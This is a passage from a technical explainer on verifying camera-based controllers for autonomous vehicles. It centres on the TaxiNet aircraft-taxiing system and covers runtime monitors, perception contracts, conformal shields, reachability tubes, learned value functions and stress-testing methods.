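The rules in the first table refer to the aircraft's true position, which the system doesn't know and needs the network to estimate. A monitor can use these rules only if another sensor, such as a satellite receiver, supplies the position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed the version that refers only to estimates, which a monitor can check by reading the network's output.

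The sizes in the second table show how this version works. Three bands and three headings give nine combinations, but the modelled aircraft never reaches two of them, such as the right band with a left heading. The remaining seven match the number of states in the assumption. With 101 bands, the count is 303 − 2 = 301, which also matches. In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. The aircraft starts on the line, each estimate leads to a known command, and each command moves the modelled aircraft in only one way, so the sequence of estimates determines where it must be.

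In this model, then, the monitor works as well without the true position as it would with it. On a real taxiway, however, a gust of wind or a slippery patch could move the aircraft into a different band from the one the monitor has calculated, and the monitor would then apply the wrong row of the table.

One could add gusts to the model, but the monitor would then have to consider several possible positions at once and reject every estimate that is dangerous in any of them. Suppose the aircraft is heading straight and could be in either the left or the right band. Six estimates are safe in each band alone, but only the three that make the controller go straight are safe in both. If the aircraft could be in the left band heading left or in the right band heading right, no estimate is safe in both cases, and the monitor would have to stop the aircraft whatever the network reported. An assumption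 over estimates alone is therefore never more lenient than one that also refers to the true state, and it can be stricter, to the point of ruling out every estimate.

### How often the network breaks the assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet's camera and network always satisfy the assumption. They instead estimated how often the assumption would fail, using 11,108 images from their industrial partner to count how often the network gave each estimate for each true position.

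The error rates in the published model are high. When the aircraft is in the left band, the network outputs the centre band 68% of the time. When the aircraft is heading right, the network outputs "right" 52% of the time, "straight" 38% and "left" 11%.

These rates and the table of tolerable estimates together give the chance of violating the assumption. An aircraft on the line and heading straight has a 29% chance of an unnecessary right turn, which puts it in the right band, heading right. The network must then give one of three tolerable estimates, and it fails to do so 26% of the time. The chance of violating the assumption within the first two pictures is therefore about 8%. In the mirror-image position on the left, the network fails only 3% of the time, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

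Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to extend the calculation to longer runs. For both networks they tried, the chance of violating the assumption tended to 1 as the run got longer, although it rose much more slowly for the more accurate one. The same is expected of any component that keeps making mistakes. If each picture carries an independent risk p of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in k pictures is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.1%, that is 63% after 1,000 pictures and over 99% after 5,000.

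The monitor stops automatic taxiing before a dangerous command takes effect, so a violation is not an accident. Analysis with PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never exceeded its limits with the monitor in place. The rising curve therefore measures how often a pilot would have to take over. If the monitor interrupts almost every run, it keeps the aircraft safe mostly by preventing automatic taxiing.

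The calculation depends on the 11,108 images being representative of the pictures the aircraft will take. It also treats the network's errors in different pictures as independent of each other once the true position is known. But a shadow that causes an error in one picture will probably cause one in the next, so violations are likely to come in clusters.

### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption does not depend on what the real network can do, so the network may be far from satisfying it. A *perception contract* uses the network's recorded behaviour from the start. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of outputs that the network may produce. The contract must meet two conditions.

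- *Conformance*: in every state and environment covered by the contract, the real output is in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the closed loop stays safe whichever outputs from M(x) the controller receives.

The contract must allow a set of outputs large enough for the network to conform to it and small enough for the controller to keep the aircraft safe, and sometimes no such set exists. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Any network conforms to a contract that allows every output, but the aircraft could then go anywhere. Allowing only the exact true value would keep the aircraft safe, but no real network conforms to that contract.

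If no contract works across the whole range of environments, engineers can narrow the range. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, automated this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds known points on the runway in each picture, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. The environment has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

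Their program samples positions and lighting conditions, records the estimates, and fits a ball, M(x), to them. It then calculates every path the aircraft could take if each estimate could be any value in the ball. If all of these paths stay within the safe corridor, the program stops. If some leave it, the program divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and fits a new contract. If all the paths are outside the corridor at the same moment, it reports a counterexample.

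After 12 rounds, the program had found a range of lighting conditions in which the contract kept the aircraft in the corridor. The range was too irregular to describe with separate limits on ambient light and sun angle. With normal ambient light and the sun at certain angles, glare hid the runway points and the estimates were poor. At the same angles but with much dimmer ambient light, the sun made up for the dimness and the estimates were good.

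The contract did not cover all of the network's outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues aimed for 90%, and calculated the number of samples they needed from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a proportion in a sample is likely to be from the true one:

n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

For a margin ε of 1 percentage point and a risk δ of 0.1%, this gives about 34,500 samples. Of the 40,000 samples used, 92.4% conformed. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, but the program had fitted the contract to the same samples. With so many samples, the resulting bias is probably small.

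The missing 7.6% is a bigger problem, because the theorem that connects the contract to the real system requires every output to conform and so doesn't apply here. In 30 new simulations within the approved lighting, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates conformed, but an average of 14 per landing broke the contract. All 30 landings still stayed in the corridor, while eight of ten landings simulated under the rejected lighting left it. These results suggest that the program separated good lighting from bad quite well. But the evidence that the aircraft lands safely comes from those 30 simulations, and 30 successes out of 30 are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

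A second experiment, with a drone flying through gates, had the same gap on a larger scale. The conformance target was only 70% because the position estimates were sensitive to fog and light. All 20 simulated flights in the approved conditions were safe, compared with one out of 20 outside them.

### Steering for the worst plausible state

A contract M gives the set M(x) of outputs that are possible in a known state x. A running system must instead infer the state from an output. The *preimage* of the contract for an output y is the set of all states x for which M(x) contains y. If the network conforms to the contract, the true state must be in that set. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) used learned sets of this kind for control.

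*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the preimage to correct a car's estimates while it drives. The car follows another vehicle in a simulator, and two networks estimate its position in the lane and its distance to the vehicle ahead. For each estimate, a third network produces a set of states the car might really be in. The program picks the riskiest one and passes it to the controller as if it were the true state. If the estimated distance is 20 metres but the true distance could be anything from 12 to 25, the controller acts on 12.

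The tests covered three controllers on three stretches of road in six kinds of weather, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect information, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks' raw estimates, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather, and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73%) safe, and the original nine stayed safe. It increased completion time by an average of 2.8%, so the car wasn't staying safe simply by driving very slowly.

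The logs of the 12 remaining failures showed that the true state had been outside the calculated set at some point, so the guarantee no longer applied. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another, and only 6 of 15 with the third. All three used the same networks and the same preimage, which Miao and colleagues had trained on about 5,000 examples from three hours of driving. The third controller probably did worse because it more often steered the car into states that were rare in those examples. If so, one cannot reuse a conformance check with a different controller.

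The method also assumes that a command that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. This is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 12 metres will also be safe with a gap of 25. It is less reasonable for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, but the same command would push a car near the right edge out of the lane. If the set includes both states, the assumption fails whichever one is treated as the riskiest.

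### Conformal shielding

Another response to uncertainty is to block any command that might be unsafe. A *shield* is a program that sits between the controller and the vehicle and blocks commands that are too dangerous in the current state. Ordinary shields must be given that state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (June 2025) instead uses a set of possible states and allows a command only if it is acceptable in every one.

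The set comes from conformal calibration, so it contains the true state with a chosen probability as long as new pictures are exchangeable with the calibration pictures. Under TaxiNet's table of tolerable estimates, if the set is "centre, straight" and "centre, heading right", the shield blocks right turns and allows the other two commands. If the set is "right band, heading right" and "centre, heading left", the first state permits only a left turn and the second forbids it. No command remains, so the vehicle is *stuck* and needs a fallback, such as stopping or alerting a human operator.

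The experiment used a small simulated robot on a taxiway. The researchers collected 5,500 camera images from random positions, trained a network on 60% of them to recognise 15 combinations of position and heading, and used 15% (825 images) for calibration. They then calculated the robot's chances of failing and of getting stuck in runs of up to 30 steps, using sets of states that should contain the true state 95%, 99% or 99.5% of the time.

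Larger sets made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck. At 95%, the robot could do better than one with an ordinary shield that trusted the network's single best guess, and it was more likely to complete its run. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than the robot with the ordinary shield. Its failure rate at those settings was lower partly because some runs ended early.

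The paper proves a limit on the risk over a whole run, but only for perfect perception. If the shield blocks every command with a risk above λ, and the vehicle never gets stuck, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ at 10%, the strictest setting in the experiment, this comes to 96% for 30 steps, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee. A limit of 5% over 30 steps would need a λ of about 0.17%, and a shield that strict would presumably leave the robot stuck far more often.

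The paper does not establish even a single-step guarantee for imperfect perception. The calibration images come from a robot without a shield, and adding the shield changes which images the robot takes, so exchangeability fails. The paper proposes collecting new calibration images with the shield in place, recalibrating, and repeating, but does not show that this works. For now, a development team can check conformance only for how the robot drives without the shield.

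### Error rates by position

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, avoids this circularity by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. A different controller changes how often the aircraft is in the right band, but not how often the network misreads a picture taken from there.

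The shield uses a range for each error rate because the data is limited. If a network makes no mistakes in 60 pictures from one position, the true error rate there could still be nearly 5%. The shield combines these ranges with everything the network has reported so far to work out which states are possible and how likely each could be. It allows a command only if the command is acceptable with a high enough probability in every case. A single misleading picture therefore does less damage than if the shield considered each picture separately.

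Scarbro and Mangal tested this on four simulated tasks, including TaxiNet, and found that it improved safety compared with earlier shields. The version with a proof is too slow for the largest models, which can only be handled by a faster version that uses sampling and has no proof. Both versions also need labelled pictures from every position, including those near the edge of the taxiway, where taking them is risky.

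Error rates given for each position still hold when the controller changes, but new light or weather can push a rate outside its range.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose measuring how likely this is before using a system somewhere new. They use the original data to build a model with a range for each rate, and calculate the system's worst-case chance of failure for any rates within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its rates are within the same ranges. This lets them state, for example, with 90% confidence that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs in the new environment.

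Suppose the range for one error rate is 2% to 6%, and the network makes 10 mistakes in 200 pictures from a new airport. The observed rate of 5% is inside the range, but if every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is also inside is only about 66%. More pictures would show whether it is. A real model has many such ranges, and all of them must hold at once, so the engineers would need many pictures from surveyed positions at the new airport before the first aircraft taxis there on its own.

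## Safe and unsafe states of the whole system

As TaxiNet's table of tolerable estimates showed, whether an error causes harm depends on the state the system is in. Take a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with brakes that respond after half a second and then reduce its speed by 5 metres a second every second. It covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If fog hides obstacles until they are 45 metres away, the car will hit a stationary one at about 7 metres a second. At the greatest safe speed v, the stopping distance is exactly 45 metres:

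0.5v + v²/10 = 45

The solution is about 18.9 metres a second. The boundary of the safe region is therefore a curve that ties speed to visibility.

Now suppose the air is clear, and the car brakes when its network reports an obstacle 50 metres away. If the obstacle is 150 metres away and the network reports 110, the 40-metre error has no effect. But if the network overestimates by 3 metres when the obstacle is near, the car starts braking at 47 metres and hits it at 5.5 metres a second. At 15 metres a second, the car would need only 30 metres to stop, so the same 3-metre error would be harmless.

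Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found the same mismatch in a simulation of TaxiNet. The aircraft taxied successfully from some starting states where the network's estimates were poor, and left the runway from others where the errors were small. Changing the error threshold for failure did not remove the mismatch. Comparing five separately trained networks didn't help much either, because their estimates were wrong but in agreement in some dangerous states and differed in some harmless ones. One has to analyse the closed loop to find out which states are safe.

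### Working backwards from failure

The analysis begins with a *failure set*, the set of states that must never occur. For the car, these are the states in which the gap to the obstacle is zero or less. For TaxiNet on a runway, they might be the states in which the aircraft is 10 metres or more from the centreline.

The *signed distance function*, l(x), measures how far a state x is from the failure set. It is positive outside the set, zero on its edge and negative inside. For the car, it is the gap. For TaxiNet, it is 10 minus the distance from the centreline, so an aircraft 7 metres out has a signed distance of 3.

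The *value function*, V(x), is the lowest signed distance reached during a run that starts in state x, up to a chosen time horizon. If the car brakes at once, V is the gap minus the stopping distance. At 20 metres a second, the stopping distance is 50 metres. With a gap of 60 metres, V is 10, so the car stops with 10 metres to spare. With a gap of 45 metres, V is −5.

The *backward reachable tube* is the set of states with V(x) ≤ 0, from which the system enters the failure set at some point before the horizon. If an aircraft leaves the runway after three seconds and returns after six, its starting state is still in the tube for an eight-second horizon.

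Few systems have a formula for V as simple as the car's. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates V numerically, by starting from the signed distance and looking one time step further ahead in each round:

new V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the old V(next state after x)

In a toy version of the taxiing task, the only state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, in multiples of 2 metres. Close to the line, the controller moves the aircraft 2 metres inwards at each time step. At 6 metres or more, the network misidentifies the edge marking as the centreline, and the controller moves the aircraft 2 metres outwards instead.

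| Distance from centreline | Next distance | V at the start | V after round 1 | V after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two rounds, the values stop changing, and the tube contains every state from 6 metres outwards. The program needs the controller's action only once for each state and never simulates a complete run.

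Real calculations use much smaller steps and interpolate when the next state falls between two grid points. As the steps shrink, the rule turns into a differential equation:

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0

Here H is the rate at which V changes as the system moves from state to state, and V equals l at the end of the horizon. Under the equation, V also equals l if the system is now at its closest approach to failure. If the closest approach is still to come, V stays constant along the system's path until that point.

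This tube describes the installed controller. Engineers can also calculate a tube for the best possible controller by choosing the command with the highest V at each step, assuming the worst possible wind or other disturbance. That tube contains only states from which no controller can guarantee escape. *GUARDIAN* (2026) combines such a calculation with proven bounds on a perception network and describes how to use the calculation as a filter. The filter passes a command if V would remain at zero or above even after the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes the command that keeps V highest.

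An approximate tube works like an approximate preimage. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), an outer approximation contains every state that may lead to failure, so every state outside it is safe. An inner approximation contains only states that must lead to failure.

### A million pictures of one runway

Calculating a tube for TaxiNet requires the steering command in every state, but the command depends on the camera image, which no formula gives. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal used a flight simulator to solve this problem. The numerical method needs the controller's action only at the grid points, so they rendered an image at each one, passed it through the network and the steering law, and recorded the command.

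The study used a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Each system state consisted of the distance from the centreline (up to 11 metres either side), the position along the runway (from 100 to 250 metres) and the heading error (up to 28 degrees either way). The grid had 101 values for each, giving 1,030,301 points. The failure set contained every state 10 metres or more from the centreline.

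They also calculated a tube for the same aircraft with perfect estimates. Even then, an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards may leave the runway because it has no room to turn. The tube for the real network contained every state in the perfect-estimate tube, plus others caused by errors in the network's estimates.

Chakraborty and Bansal simulated runs from the extra states and inspected the pictures to find out what had gone wrong. Part of the cause was the camera's position on the right wing, which gives a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline, so the tube was larger on the right.

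The tube was also unusually large for aircraft starting 110 metres along the runway, to the right of the line. The pictures from one of these runs showed that the network had mistaken a side marking for the centreline and steered towards it. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same state. It also succeeded at nine in the evening, when the marking was too dark for the network to detect. When the researchers pasted the morning marking into the night picture, the network's error shrank as they darkened the marking.

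Other states became unsafe at night. An aircraft starting near the left edge, 190 metres along the runway, left the runway at night because the centreline was not visible enough, but it taxied successfully from the same state in the morning. A single verdict on whether TaxiNet works at night would therefore be misleading.

The procedure took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering pictures and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that simulating a run from every state in the grid would have taken about 67.5 days, at six seconds a run. A simulated run needs a new picture at every step, while the tube calculation reuses pictures already rendered.

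Random testing takes less computation than simulating every state. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random runs to encounter the marking failure once, which they present as evidence that random testing struggles with rare failures. But 145 runs take less than 15 minutes, so random testing would have produced this failure about 27 times in 6.5 hours. The tube's advantage over random testing is that it shows where the dangerous states begin and end, and lets engineers compare morning with night state by state. With only a list of failed runs, they would still have to work out which failures had a common cause.

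### An indoor robot

The second vehicle is a wheeled robot that crosses an office using a colour camera. A network takes each image and outputs a point to drive towards, and a conventional planner computes a smooth path to it. The robot's state consists of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate.

Here a run also had to end at the goal, so Chakraborty and Bansal calculated a *reach-avoid tube*, the set of states from which the robot reaches the goal without hitting anything. In this case, the states outside the tube are unsafe. The grid had about 24 million points, and the work took 6.5 days, including six days for the pictures and the network. They estimated that simulating a run from every point would have taken about 11,000 days, or 30 years.

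The robot often failed to turn sharply enough near table corners and chair legs, and it tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow for it. It also drove into one particular wall. When the researchers recoloured that wall to match another one, the network chose a sensible point on the floor instead. In another run, the robot hit a glass door, presumably because the floor was visible through it.

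### Training a network to recognise unsafe pictures

A tube also provides training data, because any picture taken from a state inside it can be labelled unsafe without a person looking at it. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, calculated 12 tubes for TaxiNet, covering three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. They took 20,000 pictures for each tube and trained a second network to tell safe pictures from unsafe ones. They tested this failure detector at 5 pm, a time missing from its training data, on the same three runways and two new ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe pictures it caught, was between 90% and 97%.

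In the 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues extended this work by replacing the grid with a learned value function that takes the time of day and the cloud cover as extra inputs. Overcast skies hardly changed the tube, probably because the software averages neighbouring pixels before they reach the network. The aircraft's shadow, visible in the evening, made little difference either. Fremont and colleagues had found that shadows caused trouble for an earlier version of TaxiNet, but the two findings are consistent because Fremont and colleagues required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A shadow can push an aircraft 2 metres off course, which violates that requirement but still leaves the aircraft on the runway.

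They trained the new detector on morning and night pictures and tested it on evening pictures. To catch at least 99.5% of unsafe pictures, they set its alarm threshold by conformal calibration on unsafe pictures only. The results below are averages over five runways, except in the last column.

| Alarm threshold | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy at San Francisco, clear sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
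| Calibrated without evening pictures | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3% |
| Recalibrated with pictures from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0% |

When calibrated without evening pictures, the detector fell slightly short of the target, as one would expect, since pictures from a new time of day and new runways are not exchangeable with the calibration set. The higher recall also led to more false alarms. At San Francisco, whose runway was not in the training data, more than a quarter of all pictures raised one. Most of the detector's mistakes were close to the edge of the tube, where nearly identical pictures can have opposite labels. It also missed failures caused by yellow lines, which were absent from its training runways.

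When an alarm made the aircraft slow down, the tube shrank from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%, though this may overstate the benefit. Each alarm reduced the speed by only 0.01 metres a second, and the system processed 25 pictures a second, so even a continuous alarm would take 20 seconds to stop the aircraft. The learned value function covered only ten seconds, and some aircraft may not have reached the edge by then.

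Engineers can also use the unsafe pictures to improve TaxiNet. Chakraborty and colleagues added them, labelled with the correct positions, to the original training data and retrained the network. The tube shrank by 20%, although some states that had been safe became unsafe. On a different runway, the retrained network still failed where another runway joined from the right. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) more directly addressed the cause, which is that standard training penalises errors without regard to their consequences. It adjusted perception networks using a score for the safety of the whole system. In simulation, this made the system safer than standard training did.

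### What a grid leaves out

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid over TaxiNet's three variables, with 101 values each, needs about a million pictures. Six variables would need about a trillion, which would take more than 700 years at the speed of the TaxiNet study. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) put the practical limit at about five variables. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts it at about six on standard hardware.

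The 2016 paper avoids the limit for some systems by splitting the state into smaller groups of variables, calculating a backward reachable set for each group, and combining the results without losing accuracy. One of its examples is a drone with six state variables. A camera-based controller is presumably hard to split this way, because every command depends on a picture, which depends on both position and heading.

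The tube is also only approximate between the grid points. TaxiNet's points were 22 centimetres apart across the runway but 1.5 metres apart along it, and nobody rendered the images in between. If a marking causes network errors only over a one-metre stretch, the map could miss them, so a state labelled "safe" on such a map has not been proved safe. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, point out that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be.

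Finally, the tube holds only for the simulated scene and the chosen horizon. The TaxiNet tubes assume one runway, one kind of light, a constant speed of 5 metres a second and no wind. An aircraft drifting outwards from the centreline at half a metre a second would take 20 seconds to leave the runway, so an eight-second calculation would count its starting state as safe. A simulator with more realistic pictures still can't show a marking painted after the engineers built the scene.

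### Learned value functions

DeepReach, a program that Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training picks random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the differential equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the discrepancy. The amount of computation depends on how complicated V is, not directly on the number of variables.

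For TaxiNet, learning the tube saved little time. Chakraborty and colleagues needed about 15 hours for a learned tube that covered all the light and cloud conditions, compared with about 19 hours for a grid. They also had to train a separate network for each runway, because training a single network for all five was unstable. The benefit is greater for systems that a grid can't handle at all, such as three vehicles avoiding one another, which together have nine state variables.

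However, a learned value function can be wrong at any state. *ConDR* (2026) explains that the function is exact only if the discrepancy is zero throughout the domain, which training at a finite number of states cannot ensure. If the network returns 0.2 for a state whose true value is −0.1, the map shows a dangerous state as safe.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct for this by requiring a margin. Their program samples states that the network considers safe and simulates a run from each, using the controller that the learned value function implies. If some runs fail, the program finds the highest learned value among their starting states and from then on trusts only states above it. It repeats this with new samples until no run fails. The number of samples needed in each round is

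N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

where ε is the share of the final region that may still be unsafe and β is the risk of having drawn a misleading sample. For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. A much smaller β costs little, because N depends only on its logarithm, but halving ε doubles the number of runs.

Lin and Bansal tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, and deliberately cut the network's training short. After four rounds, the program counted only states with a learned value above about 0.37 metres as safe. This produced a usable region from a poor network, but excluded many states that were actually safe.

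With this approach, a single failed run with a high learned value can shrink the whole region. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore allow some failures and count them. For the three vehicles, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision, so they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region was safe. In another comparison for the same vehicles, lowering the share of the region guaranteed safe from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the region from 56% to 81% of the state space. They also proved that conformal prediction gives the same bound.

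### What the error bounds leave open

Like PREMAP2's percentages, a figure such as 99.979% does not reflect how often vehicles will meet each state in use. The bound also doesn't show where the remaining unsafe states are, and it assumes that the simulated vehicles move as the real ones do. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances, such as strong gusts, to future work.

For a camera-based system, even collecting the samples takes a long time. At six seconds a run on one machine, 75,683 TaxiNet runs would take more than five days, and 3.7 million would take over eight months. The original reason for calculating a tube was to avoid such simulations. The 2024 TaxiNet study gave a statistical guarantee for its failure detector but not for the learned tube that supplied the labels. The detector's recall therefore measures agreement with that tube, including any errors in it.

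Solanki and colleagues replace sampling with proof. A solver searches the whole domain for a state and time at which the network violates the differential equation by more than a set amount, ε₂, or misstates the signed distance at the end of the horizon by more than ε₁. If it finds one, the program retrains the network near that point and tries again. If no such point exists, the learned value differs from the true one by at most

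ε₁ + ε₂ × (time remaining)

With an ε₁ of 0.05 metres, an ε₂ of 0.02 metres per second and ten seconds remaining, the error is at most 0.25 metres. States with a learned value above 0.25 are safe, those below −0.25 unsafe, and those in between undetermined. The paper's worked example has only two state variables, position and velocity. The search is computationally demanding. It also needs a formula for how the system moves, so it can't handle a system with a camera unless another network models the camera.

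Two methods from 2026 try to exclude fewer safe states. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) calculates a cautious safe region in advance, with a statistical guarantee, and then re-examines excluded states near the vehicle as it moves. In simulated drone races, this raised the share of runs that reached the goal safely. *ConDR* instead trains the value function to overstate the danger, so that the learned tube should contain the true one. Its tubes were still tighter than those of the methods it was compared with, and vehicles that used them to filter their commands had fewer collisions.

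*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image for any given state. A verifier can then calculate a forward tube for the closed loop, covering the states between grid points as well, that is proven to contain every path from a given set of starting states. On four benchmarks, these tubes were between 2 and 637 times smaller than those from an earlier kind of image-generating network. But the proof covers only the system with the artificial camera, so the gap between the simulated scene and the real one remains. The paper compares the generated images with the originals by measuring average errors, and it leaves a bound on the difference between the two systems' paths to future work. According to the paper, the network may also perform poorly under large changes in lighting, which are among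 the conditions that moved the edge of TaxiNet's tube.

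## Estimating by testing where a system fails

A proof requires a model that a verifier can handle, and computing a backward reachable tube requires a grid over the state space. For a camera-controlled aircraft in changing light and weather, engineers often have neither. They can still run the whole system in a simulator under many conditions and record what happens. These tests treat the system as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

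*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines three aims that such tests can have. Let x be everything in the environment that can disturb a run, such as weather, sensor noise and other vehicles, and let p(x) be its likelihood.

| Aim | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x that makes the system violate its requirement |
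| Most-likely failure analysis | The x with the highest p(x) among those that do |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of all such x |

A developer hunting for bugs needs only one failure, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the system needs a probability.

### Falsification

Random tests find a failure quickly when failures are common. When failures are rare, testers need to know whether their search is getting closer to one, and a pass or fail result does not show this. They therefore score each run by its *robustness*, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. The size of the score shows the margin by which the run met or missed the requirement.

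For the requirement "always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline", robustness is 1.5 minus the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline in metres. Fremont and colleagues allowed TaxiNet ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres. An aircraft that starts 5 metres out, gets to 1.1 metres after eight seconds and never strays further than that therefore scores 0.4. If it instead drifts out to 4 metres later, it scores −2.5.

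The cross-entropy method is one way to search for low scores. A program draws a batch of test conditions at random, runs them, and keeps the lowest-scoring runs, for example the bottom tenth. It then changes the distribution to make similar conditions more likely and draws the next batch. Fremont and colleagues applied this method to a retrained version of TaxiNet. At first, 10% of the runs started between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway. After about 1,200 runs, the program was choosing that stretch, where another runway crosses, 79% of the time.

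Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with the largest numbers can dominate the score. If a requirement limits both the distance from the centreline and the heading error, a margin of one metre counts the same as a margin of one degree unless the tester rescales them. A search can also miss a failure that has no low scores around it, so finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

### Adaptive stress testing

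Falsification can return failures that nobody could prevent. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Because some failure is almost always possible in traffic, the method searches for the most likely one.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a program that picks disturbances, instead of training the vehicle. At each time step, the program picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance from failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing run earns the highest total reward. For example, a failure that takes three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each (0.001 in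 total) earns more than one that takes two with a probability of 0.01 each (0.0001).

The search can work without access to the simulator's internal state by choosing the seeds of its random number generator. The same seed always produces the same random events, so the program can replay a promising start and vary what follows. Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. In a variant of the method, they ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and looked for situations in which only ACAS X failed.

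In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the method to a small neural network that taxis an aircraft in a flight simulator. They began with 400 ordinary runs in varied light and cloud. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline.

They then let the search alter the camera pictures, one per second. Each picture had 8 × 16 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The search chose a limit on the change per pixel and a direction, left or right, because choosing 128 separate changes for every picture would have made the search far too large. A neural network verifier then found which change within that limit moved the steering command furthest in that direction.

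When each pixel could change by at most 0.027, the search found no way to push the aircraft 10 metres off the line. With a limit of 0.028, it found one that took 26 seconds. At 0.04, steering the aircraft constantly left was enough and took 11 seconds. At 0.035, steering constantly left failed, but the search found that turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left worked. Random changes of the same size never moved it more than 5 metres.

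These failures are extremely unlikely under the study's noise model. The reported likelihoods imply a standard deviation of 0.01, so even the most likely failure in the study, the 11-second failure, requires a disturbance of four standard deviations in every picture. But the model treats disturbances in successive pictures as independent. A puddle or skid mark stays in view for several seconds, so a real sequence of bad pictures could be much more likely than it is under the model.

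The cause of the failure was the more useful result. The search had darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway and steered the aircraft across the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap.

The best search algorithm depends on the problem. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more likely to occur than those from a tree search, and found them more efficiently. In the taxiing study, tree search found the more likely failure when there were two disturbances to choose from, and deep reinforcement learning did when there were six. Tree search took one to six hours, and deep reinforcement learning took at least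 24.

### Importance sampling

Neither search shows how often the system will fail, because both seek out bad conditions. Importance sampling also favours bad conditions, but corrects for this afterwards. As Stanford AI Lab explains, the tester draws conditions from a distribution q(x) that produces many failures. The tester then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), the true likelihood of its conditions divided by their likelihood in the tests. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

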